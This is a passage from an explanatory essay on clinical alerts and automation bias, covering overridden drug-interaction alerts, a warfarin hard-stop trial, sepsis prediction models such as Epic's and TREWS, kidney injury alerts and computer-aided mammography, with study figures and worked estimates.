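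Such cases show that patients have died after alarms that nobody acted on. Like the air accident investigations, they can't show how often this happens. They also can't show that a quieter ward would have saved a particular patient. A silenced alarm is the clearest case, since someone must have switched it off, but an investigator still has to work out whether that person was worn down by false alarms, misjudged the patient or meant to turn it back on.

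## Drug-safety alerts that prescribers override

Prescribing software records the alerts that doctors dismiss, so researchers can count overrides exactly, but they have found it much harder to agree on which overrides were mistakes.

### What the software checks

When a doctor enters a drug, the prescribing software compares it with the patient's record and a database of drug information. An interaction check looks for drugs on the patient's list that are dangerous to combine with the new one. An allergy check looks for a recorded allergy to the drug or to chemically related drugs. A dose check compares the amount with the usual range, in some systems allowing for weight or kidney function. Other checks look for duplicate prescriptions and for drugs that are unsuitable in pregnancy, in old age or with a particular illness.

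If a check finds a problem, a warning window opens. With a *soft stop*, the doctor can cancel the order or go ahead, often after choosing a reason from a list. A *hard stop* blocks the order, sometimes until a pharmacist lifts the block.

Drug-safety alerts depend on records that are often incomplete and on rules that ignore much of what the doctor knows. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, list the reasons doctors gave for overriding alerts in 23 studies. Some said the drug list was out of date, the patient did not have the recorded allergy, or the two drugs were unlikely to interact when given by that route. Others said the patient had already taken the same combination safely.

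The software also misses dangers. Patient Safety Solutions' *How Are Alerts in Ambulatory CPOE Doing* (2021) cites tests in which prescribing systems averaged 98.4% on allergies in 2018 but only 33.2% on drugs that were wrong for the patient's diagnosis.

### How many overrides are justified

Prescribers override 79.8% of drug-drug interaction alerts, according to the pooled estimate in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a review of 44 studies. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The review is a preprint that had not yet passed peer review.

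A rate of 80% would be reassuring if nearly all the overridden alerts were false and alarming if most were true. In Poly and colleagues' review, the share of overrides that researchers judged appropriate ran from 29.4% to 100%. It varied by type of alert, and within each type it varied by study:

| Alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
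| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Interaction | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |

(The table uses the review's figures for individual studies, which don't always match the ranges in its abstract. For interaction alerts, the abstract puts the top of the range at 95%.)

Most overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug alerts seem to be sound. For interaction alerts, whether an override is considered sound depends heavily on who is judging. Two of the studies covered 2009 to 2011, and doctors overrode about 60% of interaction alerts in each. One team judged 12% of those overrides appropriate, and the other judged 68% appropriate. Out of 100 alerts, that makes about 7 corrective overrides and 53 harmful ones by the first team's count, but 41 and 19 by the second's, so overriding passes the override test only in the second study.

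To judge an override, a research team writes criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and clinical experience, and revises them until everyone agrees. Pharmacists or doctors then read the patient's chart and apply the criteria. Poly and colleagues describe the agreement between these assessors as excellent, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.97. (Kappa is 0 if two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree.) A high kappa shows only that two assessors applied their team's criteria in the same way. Another team might have chosen different criteria, as the gap between 12% and 68% suggests.

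Reviewers can disagree about whether an override is appropriate when the doctor gives the most common reason, "will monitor". For example, a doctor might prescribe two drugs that together can raise a patient's potassium to a dangerous level, and say that they will monitor it. One team might accept this, while another might count the override as inappropriate unless the chart shows a blood test. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that many of the available reasons committed the doctor to a later action that the doctor then had to remember. Other reasons relied on a colleague, who often could not see what the doctor had entered, and some had nothing to do with interactions. The reason a doctor selects from such a list is therefore poor evidence of what the doctor was thinking.

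Medical writers usually blame alert fatigue for the overrides, but few measure it. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one stated how to tell whether alert fatigue was present, and it used the number of alerts, which is a possible cause of fatigue rather than a sign of it. Only three reported how many overrides were inappropriate.

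Ray and colleagues point out that doctors with alert fatigue would be expected to override every kind of alert at about the same rate. If they override some kinds much more than others, they may be misjudging particular dangers, and cutting the number of alerts might not help. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from a baseline. Few hospitals can do that, because someone would need to have assessed the responses before fatigue set in. One of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, by Bryant and colleagues, covered four days in June 2013. It found that doctors overrode about 95% of interaction alerts even after intensive efforts to reduce the number of alerts. Bryant and colleagues concluded that alert fatigue did not seem to contribute to the overrides.

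### Harm to patients

Only 5 of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked at whether drugs harmed patients, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm. This is consistent with the assessors identifying real dangers. But patients whose doctors override serious alerts may also be sicker or have no safer drug available, so they might have come to more harm anyway.

Controlled comparisons avoid much of this problem, although they test the alerts rather than the overrides. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) covers eight studies, seven of them randomised, that compared care with and without interaction alerts in a total of 43,413 patients. The alerts roughly doubled the odds that prescribers took the action the alerts were meant to encourage. The odds of the harmful interactions that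 the alerts targeted were 14% lower, but the uncertainty ranged from 44% lower to 34% higher. Death rates were similar, at 0.14% with alerts and 0.07% without, but deaths were too rare to show whether alerts affected mortality.

A five-year study of five Australian hospitals also found no benefit from drug-interaction alerts. Melissa Baysari, who led the study, said in *Australian Pharmacist*'s "Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?" that the alerts reduced neither clinically relevant interactions nor harm to patients. Her team had trouble finding hospitals willing to leave the alerts off because everyone assumed they worked.

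Alerts can bring no measurable benefit even though ignoring some of them does harm. An alert can help only if it is correct, the doctor did not already know about the danger, and the doctor then changes the order. When doctors override four in five, few alerts are likely to meet all three conditions. Many needless alerts could also hide the benefit of a few good ones.

### Students who trusted the software too much

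Medical students trusted prescribing software too much in one experiment, although the override figures suggest that doctors trust it too little. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine imaginary patients. Each patient had a list of three or eight medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient. The students had to prescribe all the medicines except that one, and they could look up any medicine in a standard drug reference with a click.

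The students got no alerts for three of the patients, and they knew this. For another three, the software correctly warned about the dangerous medicine. For the last three, it missed the dangerous medicine and falsely warned about a safe one. The experimenters had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always check them against the reference.

| Alerts | Prescribed the dangerous medicine | Left out the safe medicine |
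|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the dangerous prescriptions. With wrong alerts, the students prescribed the dangerous medicine (an omission error) and left out the safe one (a commission error) far more often than with no alerts. Omission errors rose by 28.7 percentage points, and commission errors rose almost ninefold, by 56.9 percentage points. Lyell and colleagues describe both differences as percentage increases.

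With both kinds of error added together, the students made an average of 0.57 errors per patient without alerts, 0.14 with correct alerts and 1.42 with wrong ones. Software that acted on its own alerts would make no errors when they were correct and two per patient when they were wrong. If these rates stay constant, the students make fewer errors with alerts than without them as long as the alerts are wrong for fewer than about a third of patients. They make fewer errors than the software alone once the alerts are wrong for more than about 19% of patients. In the experiment, the alerts were wrong for half the patients, so the students made fewer errors than the software would have made alone, but more than they would have made without alerts.

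The design probably exaggerates the omission errors. Every patient had exactly one dangerous medicine, and the software raised at most one planned alert per patient. A student who had dealt with a false alarm might have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking. Lyell and colleagues did not test a missing alert without a false one beside it, so distraction by the false alert may account for part of the 77.8%.

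The students accepted 64% of false alarms, while working doctors override about 80% of all interaction alerts. Experience could explain much of the difference, since only 7 of the 120 students had any training in electronic prescribing and none had spent years overriding needless alerts on a ward. But doctors who have learned to dismiss alerts may still assume that a prescription is safe when no alert appears, because false alarms mainly weaken compliance (acting on alerts) rather than reliance (trusting their absence). The same doctor could therefore override a correct alert and miss an error that triggers no alert.

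### The effort of checking

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) used a log of every click on the drug reference to identify which students had checked the medicines. Students looked up the dangerous medicine in 47% of cases without alerts and in 44% with a correct alert, but in only 15% when the software flagged a different medicine. With wrong alerts, 46% of those who looked up the dangerous medicine still prescribed it, compared with 83% of those who did not.

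Reduced checking explains only part of the harm from wrong alerts. When the experimenters did not interrupt the students, wrong alerts raised the share who prescribed the dangerous medicine from 47% to 77%. If students given wrong alerts had looked up the medicine as often as they did without alerts, and their error rates with and without looking had stayed the same, about 65% would still have prescribed it. Even less of the increase is due to reduced checking if the calculation starts from the error rates without alerts. Students who opened the right page may have skimmed it or read it without taking in the warning, which may also have happened in Manzey and colleagues' capsule simulator.

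Why people don't check is less clear, but one explanation is that the bias grows with the effort of checking. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies, six of them in health care, and found the bias in single tasks too, although researchers had mostly thought it appeared only when people had several tasks at once. These single tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and verifying the automation's output took a lot of mental effort. A pilot can compare a fire message with a few gauges, but a doctor who wants to verify a drug interaction may have to look up two drugs and then consider the patient's kidney function, other illnesses and recent blood tests.

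The prescribing experiment gives this explanation little support. Students found patients with eight medicines more demanding than patients with three, but made no more automation-bias errors on them. In a separate analysis, students who prescribed the dangerous medicine reported less mental effort than those who avoided it. Neither result rules the explanation out, because a longer list of medicines doesn't make the flagged one harder to look up, and students who skip the checking find the task easier. A better test would vary the effort needed to verify a single alert, for instance by putting the relevant facts on one page or spreading them over five.

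### A hard stop on warfarin

If doctors dismiss too many true alerts, a hospital could stop them from dismissing any. Two hospitals in Philadelphia tried this in a randomised trial that began in August 2006, which Brian Strom and colleagues published in 2010. The trial concerned warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already phoned doctors who had prescribed the two together, but some doctors kept prescribing both.

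*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial, in which researchers assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all junior doctors, to either the usual phone calls or a new alert that blocked the order. The alert described the combination as completely prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could bypass the block by phoning the pharmacy or by entering the one accepted reason, preventing a particular kind of pneumonia. They entered that reason for only seven alerts.

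The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 57% of the 194 hard stops. In the control group, where the computer silently recorded when an alert would have appeared, they did so in 13.5% of 148 cases. Strom and Schinnar write that clinicians with the hard stop were 88% less likely to reorder the drug, but 88% is the reduction in the statistically adjusted odds. Clinicians reordered the drug in 43% of cases with the hard stop and 86.5% without it, a reduction of about half. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined.

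In four patients, the hard stop delayed treatment that they needed:

- One patient waited three days for the antibiotic.
- A critically ill patient did not get the antibiotic to prevent an infection.
- Two patients went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days.

The university's ethics board judged the delays serious enough to end the trial early, although nobody found an infection or a clot that they had caused. The board had at first doubted whether the trial was ethical, because it was so sure the alert would work that it did not want to withhold it from the control group.

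The trial's measure of success helps explain how it could produce both a promising result and a safety problem. The trial counted an order as a success if the doctor gave up on it after the hard stop, whether or not the patient needed the drug. The wording of the alert may also have contributed, because it allowed for an urgent need for the antibiotic but not for warfarin. A doctor trying to start warfarin read only that the order would go through once the patient stopped taking the antibiotic.

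It's hard to say whether the ethics board was right. The 194 alerts concerned only 52 patients, so many must have been repeated attempts to prescribe for the same person. If the difference of almost 44 percentage points applied to patients, the hard stop kept about 23 of them from being prescribed both drugs, or roughly six for each delay. On that estimate, the hard stop did more good than harm unless a delay was more than six times as harmful as a prescription for both drugs. That comparison could go either way, because most patients who take both drugs for a few days will not bleed badly, and most who miss warfarin for a day will not have a clot. The hard stop may also have protected fewer patients than estimated, because the pharmacists' phone calls could have stopped some of the control group's prescriptions later. Strom and Schinnar write that to settle the matter, someone would have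 to check the records of patients who received both drugs for signs of harm. They also don't report how many similar delays occurred in the control group, although doctors sometimes forget a drug even when there is no alert.

Later reviews have treated the trial as a reason for caution, but not as conclusive. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites it in urging close attention to unintended consequences. TechTarget reports that Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, see an important role for hard stops but want hospitals to involve users in designing them and to look carefully for harm. One study in their review attributed doctors' acceptance of hard stops to how rarely they appeared.

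### Ranking the alerts

The right to override protects patients who need a drug in spite of the warning, such as the four in Philadelphia, but it also lets doctors dismiss true alerts along with false ones. This trade-off is hard to settle for interaction alerts because the two teams disagreed about which overrides from 2009 to 2011 were appropriate. By the first team's count, a hard stop that nobody could lift would have prevented 53 bad prescriptions and blocked 7 good ones for every 100 alerts. By the second team's count, it would have prevented 19 and blocked 41, so it would be worthwhile only if a bad prescription does more than twice as much harm as a blocked good one.

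These averages hide large differences between drug pairs, which are the main argument for ranking alerts. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a guide from the US government's patient-safety agency, recommends removing alerts of little clinical importance, tailoring the rest to the patient and interrupting doctors only for severe dangers. For example, a warning about a drug that can damage the kidneys would appear only for patients whose test results put them at high risk. PSNet presents aviation as a model of showing pilots only the most important alerts, although the many needless collision-avoidance orders suggest that the industry has not fully achieved this.

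Assessors judged at least 82% of overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug alerts appropriate in every study that reported the figure, so these alerts seem the easiest to cut back. For allergy alerts, improving accuracy is safer than switching them off, because a true alert can prevent a fatal reaction. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) investigates improving accuracy with evidence that a patient tolerates the drug.

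Narrowly targeted alerts can produce few false alarms of at least one kind. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* reports a pilot trial in a large American health system of alerts for two blood thinners. The alerts appeared only when an order departed from the instructions on the drug's label. Incomplete data caused false alerts in 16 of 243 cases (6.6%). That figure excludes alerts that were technically correct but useless to the doctor, which are the usual complaint.

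Most of the other evidence for ranking concerns the number of alerts, not patients' health. PSNet describes a programme for American veterans' clinics that combined these principles with training and achieved a "small but meaningful" reduction in alerts. Showing minor warnings on the screen without interrupting the doctor is less drastic than removing them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reports positive results in every study of such passive alerts, but none of those studies was randomised. Randomised studies do support interrupting alerts, though Holbrook and colleagues' results suggest that the evidence is stronger for changes in prescriptions than for improvements in patients' health.

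The people who could remove alerts also have reasons to keep them. PSNet reports that software developers fear being held liable if a patient is harmed after they remove a warning. Baysari argues that adding more alerts shifts responsibility from the hospital to the doctor, who must pick out the ones that matter and takes the blame for missing one.

Ranking alerts is still probably better than letting prescribers dismiss every alert with a quick click or blocking every order that triggers one. It lets a hospital reserve hard stops for the few drug combinations that almost no patient should receive, with a pharmacist on call to lift the block immediately. The combination of warfarin and the antibiotic did not qualify for a hard stop, because some patients needed both.

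## Warnings of sepsis and kidney injury

A warning of sepsis is harder to check than a drug-interaction warning or a heart alarm. A doctor can look up the two drugs, and a nurse can go and look at the patient, but no single test confirms sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Bacteria in a blood sample can take a day or more to grow, and early signs such as a fast pulse or confusion have many other causes.

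A bedside monitor sounds when one reading crosses a limit, whereas a sepsis model combines vital signs, blood results, diagnoses and other record entries into a risk score and triggers an alert when the score crosses a limit. The model is supposed to warn hours ahead, so an alert can be right even if the patient looks well. In the nursing editorial *Deciding with the machine*, Limongi (2026) imagines a nurse dismissing the third sepsis alert of the night, each for a patient she has examined and considers stable. He argues that alerts should show which readings triggered them and how uncertain they are. That would help her spot when an alert was triggered by a fast pulse caused by pain, for example, but she would still have to wait to find out whether the prediction was right.

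A doctor may not learn whether a sepsis alert was correct, even after waiting to see how the patient does. If she gives antibiotics and the patient stays well, either the alert was false or the treatment worked. Clinicians therefore get poor feedback on when to trust these alerts.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.63, meaning the model had a 63% chance of giving a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. Random scoring would give 50%.

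*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, reports that the alert caught 33% of sepsis cases, wrongly flagged 17% of the other patients, and had a positive predictive value of 12%. At those rates, about 70 of every 1,000 hospitalisations would involve sepsis, and the alert would catch 23 of them and miss 47. It would also raise about 160 false alarms, so it would flag roughly 18% of all patients.

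Epic had reported much better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be clinically useful. Results also varied between hospitals, with *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* citing areas under the curve from 0.47 to 0.83.

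Another problem was that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the alert could just repeat the doctor's suspicion. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's performance fell from 87% to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. It presents these figures as the share of cases in which the model identified high-risk patients, but they look like areas under the curve. If so, the model did little better than chance before clinicians ordered a blood culture, when a warning would have helped most. Staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

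In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital system can train on data from its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. They set the threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The table converts their results to numbers per 1,000 visits.

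| Health system | Sepsis cases | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 41 | 25 | 16 | 165 | 13% |
| Oregon | 64 | 38 | 26 | 109 | 26% |
| Emory | 35 | 21 | 14 | 63 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 18 | 11 | 7 | 43 | 20% |

The new version is clearly better than the old one, whose positive predictive value was only 7% to 14% when it caught the same share of cases in these hospitals. The new version did nearly as well when the researchers counted only warnings that came before the clinicians' first order for antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that can show organs are short of oxygen). But the table leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model can't score them reliably. In Michigan they made up 30% of sepsis cases, and counting them as misses would lower the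 share caught there from 60% to 42%.

The table also counts each patient once, while the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Staff would have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

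These results may overstate the model's accuracy, because a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics. If a doctor believed a false alert and ordered both, the alert would count as correct, and untreated sepsis would not count as a miss. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They found no change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which suggests that the first problem had little effect.

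### Seventeen thousand dismissals

Johns Hopkins University developed another model, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), and its researchers recorded what clinicians did with the alerts at five hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020. TREWS puts an icon on the patient list instead of showing a pop-up. Clinicians who click the icon see the readings behind the alert and a prompt to say whether the patient has sepsis. At one hospital, TREWS replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met a fixed set of criteria, according to the interview study *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*.

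Clinicians evaluated 89% of all alerts, and 73% of all alerts within three hours. They confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. The researchers later used the patients' records to determine who had developed sepsis. The figures below are reconstructed from their published results, and most are approximate.

| What happened | Patients with sepsis | Patients without sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician confirmed the alert | 5,388 | 5,260 |
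| Clinician dismissed the alert | 2,200 | 15,400 |
| Nobody evaluated the alert | 440 | 2,900 |
| No alert | 1,772 | 436,000 |

The clinicians made about seven corrective overrides for every harmful one, so they easily passed the override test. Following every alert they evaluated would have produced about 20,650 errors, and the clinicians made about 7,460. Their decisions were an improvement unless missing a case of sepsis is more than seven times as bad as treating a patient who doesn't have it. It could well be, since untreated sepsis can be fatal.

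The comparison with the alert at its best setting is less favourable to the clinicians. If the model's scores followed the bell curves assumed in the first section, a higher threshold would have caught about 5,900 sepsis cases with the same 5,260 false alarms, while the clinicians confirmed 5,388 cases. Real risk scores rarely follow such neat curves, so this estimate is rough, but it means that the 15,400 corrective overrides don't prove that the clinicians added knowledge the model lacked.

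The labels are uncertain too. Clinicians judged whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, so a dismissal could be right even if the patient developed sepsis the next day. But the definition of sepsis depended partly on clinicians' orders, which would make their judgements look more accurate than they were.

### Prompt confirmation and survival

Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, deaths were 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the TREWS alert within three hours, after adjustment for other differences between the patients. That was a relative reduction of 18.7%. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* notes that nobody randomised the clinicians' responses, so the patients may have differed in other ways. (The university and one of its researchers also have a financial interest in the company that holds the licence for TREWS.)

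Clinicians may promptly confirm the cases that are easiest to recognise and treat, which would make prompt confirmation appear to reduce deaths even if it had no effect. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 patients with sepsis have typical symptoms and a 14% risk of death, while the other 300 have confusing symptoms and a 22% risk. If clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the typical cases and 40% of the confusing ones, and confirmation does not change any patient's risk, the death rate would be 15.4% among patients with prompt confirmation and 18.5% among the rest, a gap of 3.1 points.

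The researchers adjusted for severity and other recorded characteristics, which would remove part of such a gap but not the part due to unrecorded differences. They found that clinicians dismissed alerts more often during evening and night shifts, and when patients lacked the key symptoms of sepsis or were more severely ill. A doctor with time to answer an alert promptly may also have time to notice other problems.

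Prompt confirmation of an alert was associated with an antibiotic order about 1.85 hours earlier. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. At that rate, treating patients 1.85 hours earlier would lower mortality by roughly 7% in relative terms, well short of the 18.7% difference. Closer attention or other treatments could account for the rest, but so could differences between the patients.

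Even if prompt confirmation did save lives, the benefit might have come from acting on the alert quickly rather than from having a person approve it. All the patients in this comparison had sepsis, so every dismissal was a harmful override, and the comparison could not measure any benefit from clinicians rejecting false alarms. Taken at face value, the lower mortality supports treating patients without waiting for confirmation.

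### Showing the alert on some wards first

A randomised trial can avoid the problem of easier patients getting faster responses. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, tested a sepsis alert on 60,055 patients in five Saudi hospitals. The alert used a simple rule instead of a learned model. It appeared when a patient had at least two of three signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state) within 12 hours.

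At first the computer recorded alerts on every ward without showing them to staff. The researchers then made the alerts visible on one group of wards after another, in random order, until all the wards had them. This design, called a *stepped-wedge* trial, lets a hospital introduce an alert everywhere and still have a comparison group, but patients with the visible alert tend to come later than those without. The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and the covid pandemic changed who was in hospital during that time. Covid patients made up 5.2% of the group without visible alerts and 11.8% of the group with them.

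Critical Care Reviews, which summarises medical trials, gives the main results:

| Outcome | Alert hidden | Alert visible |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital within 90 days | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| Triggered an alert | 17.6% | 14.6% |
| Of those, lactate test within 12 hours | 10.3% | 14.2% |
| Of those, intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 6.8% | 14.4% |
| Of those, new antibiotics during the ward stay | 72.2% | 80.8% |

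The crude death rates were almost the same with and without the visible alert. After adjustment for the time period and differences between wards, the risk of death was 15% lower with the visible alert (uncertainty range 7% to 23%). The adjustment is reasonable because more of the later patients had covid or weakened immune systems, but the whole benefit depends on it.

The reduction in deaths also seems large given how little the staff's treatment of patients changed. By the trial's estimate, the alert prevented one death for every 206 patients screened. About 30 of those patients would have triggered an alert. Among those 30, two or three more than before would have received new antibiotics, and about as many more would have received fluids promptly. Preventing a death with so few extra treatments would be remarkable, unless the alert worked mostly by speeding up treatment that patients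 would have received anyway.

The visible alert may also have caused harm. With it, the adjusted odds of starting dialysis or similar treatment were 20% higher, and the odds of a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics were 30% higher. However, infections with new drug-resistant bacteria became less common.

Seven earlier randomised trials of sepsis alerts, with a total of 3,409 sepsis patients, did not settle whether alerts reduce deaths. The pooled odds of death were 16% lower with alerts, but the uncertainty range ran from 40% lower to 18% higher. In the four trials that reported antibiotic timing, patients received antibiotics only about five minutes sooner on average with alerts. A trial of a machine-learning alert in an emergency department in Thailand found a clearer effect on timing. According to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*,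 a 2025 review, 68% of sepsis patients in its alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% under standard care.

### Kidney alerts that are right but change little

Alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, usually detect a change that has already happened. The kidneys clear a waste product called creatinine from the blood, and the computer raises an alert when a patient's creatinine level has risen by a set amount. A doctor can confirm the rise quickly, but finding its cause, which might be dehydration, a drug or a blocked urinary tract, takes longer. There is often no specific treatment.

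The first randomised trial, at the University of Pennsylvania, assigned 1,201 patients to an alert and 1,192 to usual care. *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review for children's kidney specialists, reports no difference between the groups after seven days in a combined measure of creatinine, dialysis and death. Doctors in the alert group didn't call in kidney specialists more often, prescribe fewer drugs that can harm the kidneys or order more creatinine tests.

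Even an alert that changes what doctors do may not help patients. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, tested an alert combined with a set of recommended measures in a randomised trial of 2,208 patients in China. Doctors diagnosed kidney injury and intervened more often, but patients' kidneys did not recover better in the short term. The alert worked as designed, and the lack of benefit was apparently due to the treatment.

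*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. It found no reduction in deaths, but kidney injury was less likely to get worse. Doctors also consulted kidney specialists more often, used more dialysis and later prescribed fewer anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can damage the kidneys. More dialysis could mean that doctors caught serious cases in time, or that they treated patients who would have recovered without it.

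Alerts can have medical consequences even when they only provide information. A six-hospital trial enrolled 6,030 patients between 2018 and 2019 without needing their consent, partly because the alert seemed unlikely to affect their welfare, according to *Non-linear association between AKI alert detection rate by physicians and medical costs*. The change in dialysis rates makes that assumption hard to defend.

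### Letting the alert order a test

The sepsis and kidney injury trials compared clinicians who saw an alert with clinicians who did not, so they can't show whether clinicians do better than the alert alone. Testing that would require another group of patients for whom the alert triggered treatment automatically. Researchers have found this kind of comparison easier to make outside medicine.

Hospitals' hesitation is understandable. Epic's second version had positive predictive values of 13% to 26%, so most of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Giving antibiotics to every flagged patient would be worthwhile only if delaying treatment for sepsis was at least three to seven times as bad as treating someone without it. That may be true of a patient who is deteriorating fast, but many flagged patients are stable enough for a doctor to examine them first.

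A safer trial could begin with a blood test. Even when staff in the Saudi hospitals could see the alert, only 14.2% of flagged patients had a lactate test within 12 hours. A hospital could randomly choose half its wards to order the test automatically after an alert and leave the order to a clinician on the other half. Doctors on all the wards would still decide about antibiotics, so the trial would test the value of human approval at a step where a false alarm would lead to little more than an unnecessary blood sample.

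## Computer marks on mammograms and other medical tests

A doctor who dismisses a sepsis alert may never find out whether the alert was correct, but a breast cancer that a radiologist dismisses usually comes to light later. Researchers can therefore take old mammograms with known outcomes, show them to radiologists with and without a computer's advice, and count the radiologists' mistakes.

### What the software marks and who looks first

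A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast, and screening programmes usually take two views of each breast. Detection software marks areas with patterns that can indicate cancer, such as dense masses or specks of calcium. Newer systems also score how likely each area, or the whole examination, is to show cancer. Radiologists and other trained staff, known in screening as *readers*, review the images and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

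Software and readers can work together in several ways, all of which leave the final decision to people. With the early aids, readers were supposed to study the films on their own first, then check the marks for anything they had missed. Other systems show the marks from the start. Where two people normally read every mammogram independently, software can replace one of them, and a further reader or a consensus meeting settles disagreements. Software can also assess each mammogram first and determine how many people read it.

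Most flags are false because few women have cancer at any one screening. In *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, an AI system flagged 7.1% of examinations, and 1.5% of those showed cancer. The AI caught 67% of the cancers, while radiologists caught 70% but recalled 22.5% of the women. At these rates, about one in 1,800 of the women the AI did not flag had cancer, so a reader has good reason to be reassured when there is no flag.

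### Cancers that the computer left unmarked

In a British trial, 50 readers judged the same 180 mammograms with and without an early detection aid, which made no significant difference to their accuracy on average. But the aid had missed only about 16 of the cancers in the trial, too few to show how readers behave when it fails. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) therefore used a new set of 30 cancers and 30 normal mammograms, with many more of the aid's failures. Twenty readers from the trial judged this set with the aid's marks and recalled so few of the cancers (52%) that the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge it without the marks.

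| Mammograms | Number | Recalled without the aid | Recalled with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place | 10 | 90% | 81% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 66% | 53% |
| Cancer, unmarked | 9 | 46% | 21% |
| Normal, marked | 12 | 13% | 8% |
| Normal, unmarked | 18 | 12% | 6% |

The readers with the aid recalled fewer mammograms in every row, even when the aid had marked the cancer correctly. Missing marks can't explain that. The two groups were different people, whom nobody had assigned at random, and the group with the aid may simply have been more reluctant to recall anyone. Still, the unmarked cancers stand out. On the bell curves used in earlier sections, a general reluctance large enough to explain the other four rows would have lowered recall of unmarked cancers from 46% to about 33%, not 21%. So perhaps half of the fall came from the missing marks.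 (Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Without them, recall of unmarked cancers still fell from 54% to 33%.)

The readers had learned from the trial that a mammogram with no marks usually had no cancer. The aid put an average of two marks on each case, nearly all of them false, so unmarked mammograms were unusual. Each set of 60 in the trial contained 6 to 11 unmarked normal mammograms and one or two unmarked cancers, so the chance of cancer in an unmarked case was between 8% and 25%. In the new set it was 33%, and nobody had told the readers of this change. Of the ten who answered a questionnaire afterwards, five thought the marks had become more useful because there were fewer distracting ones.

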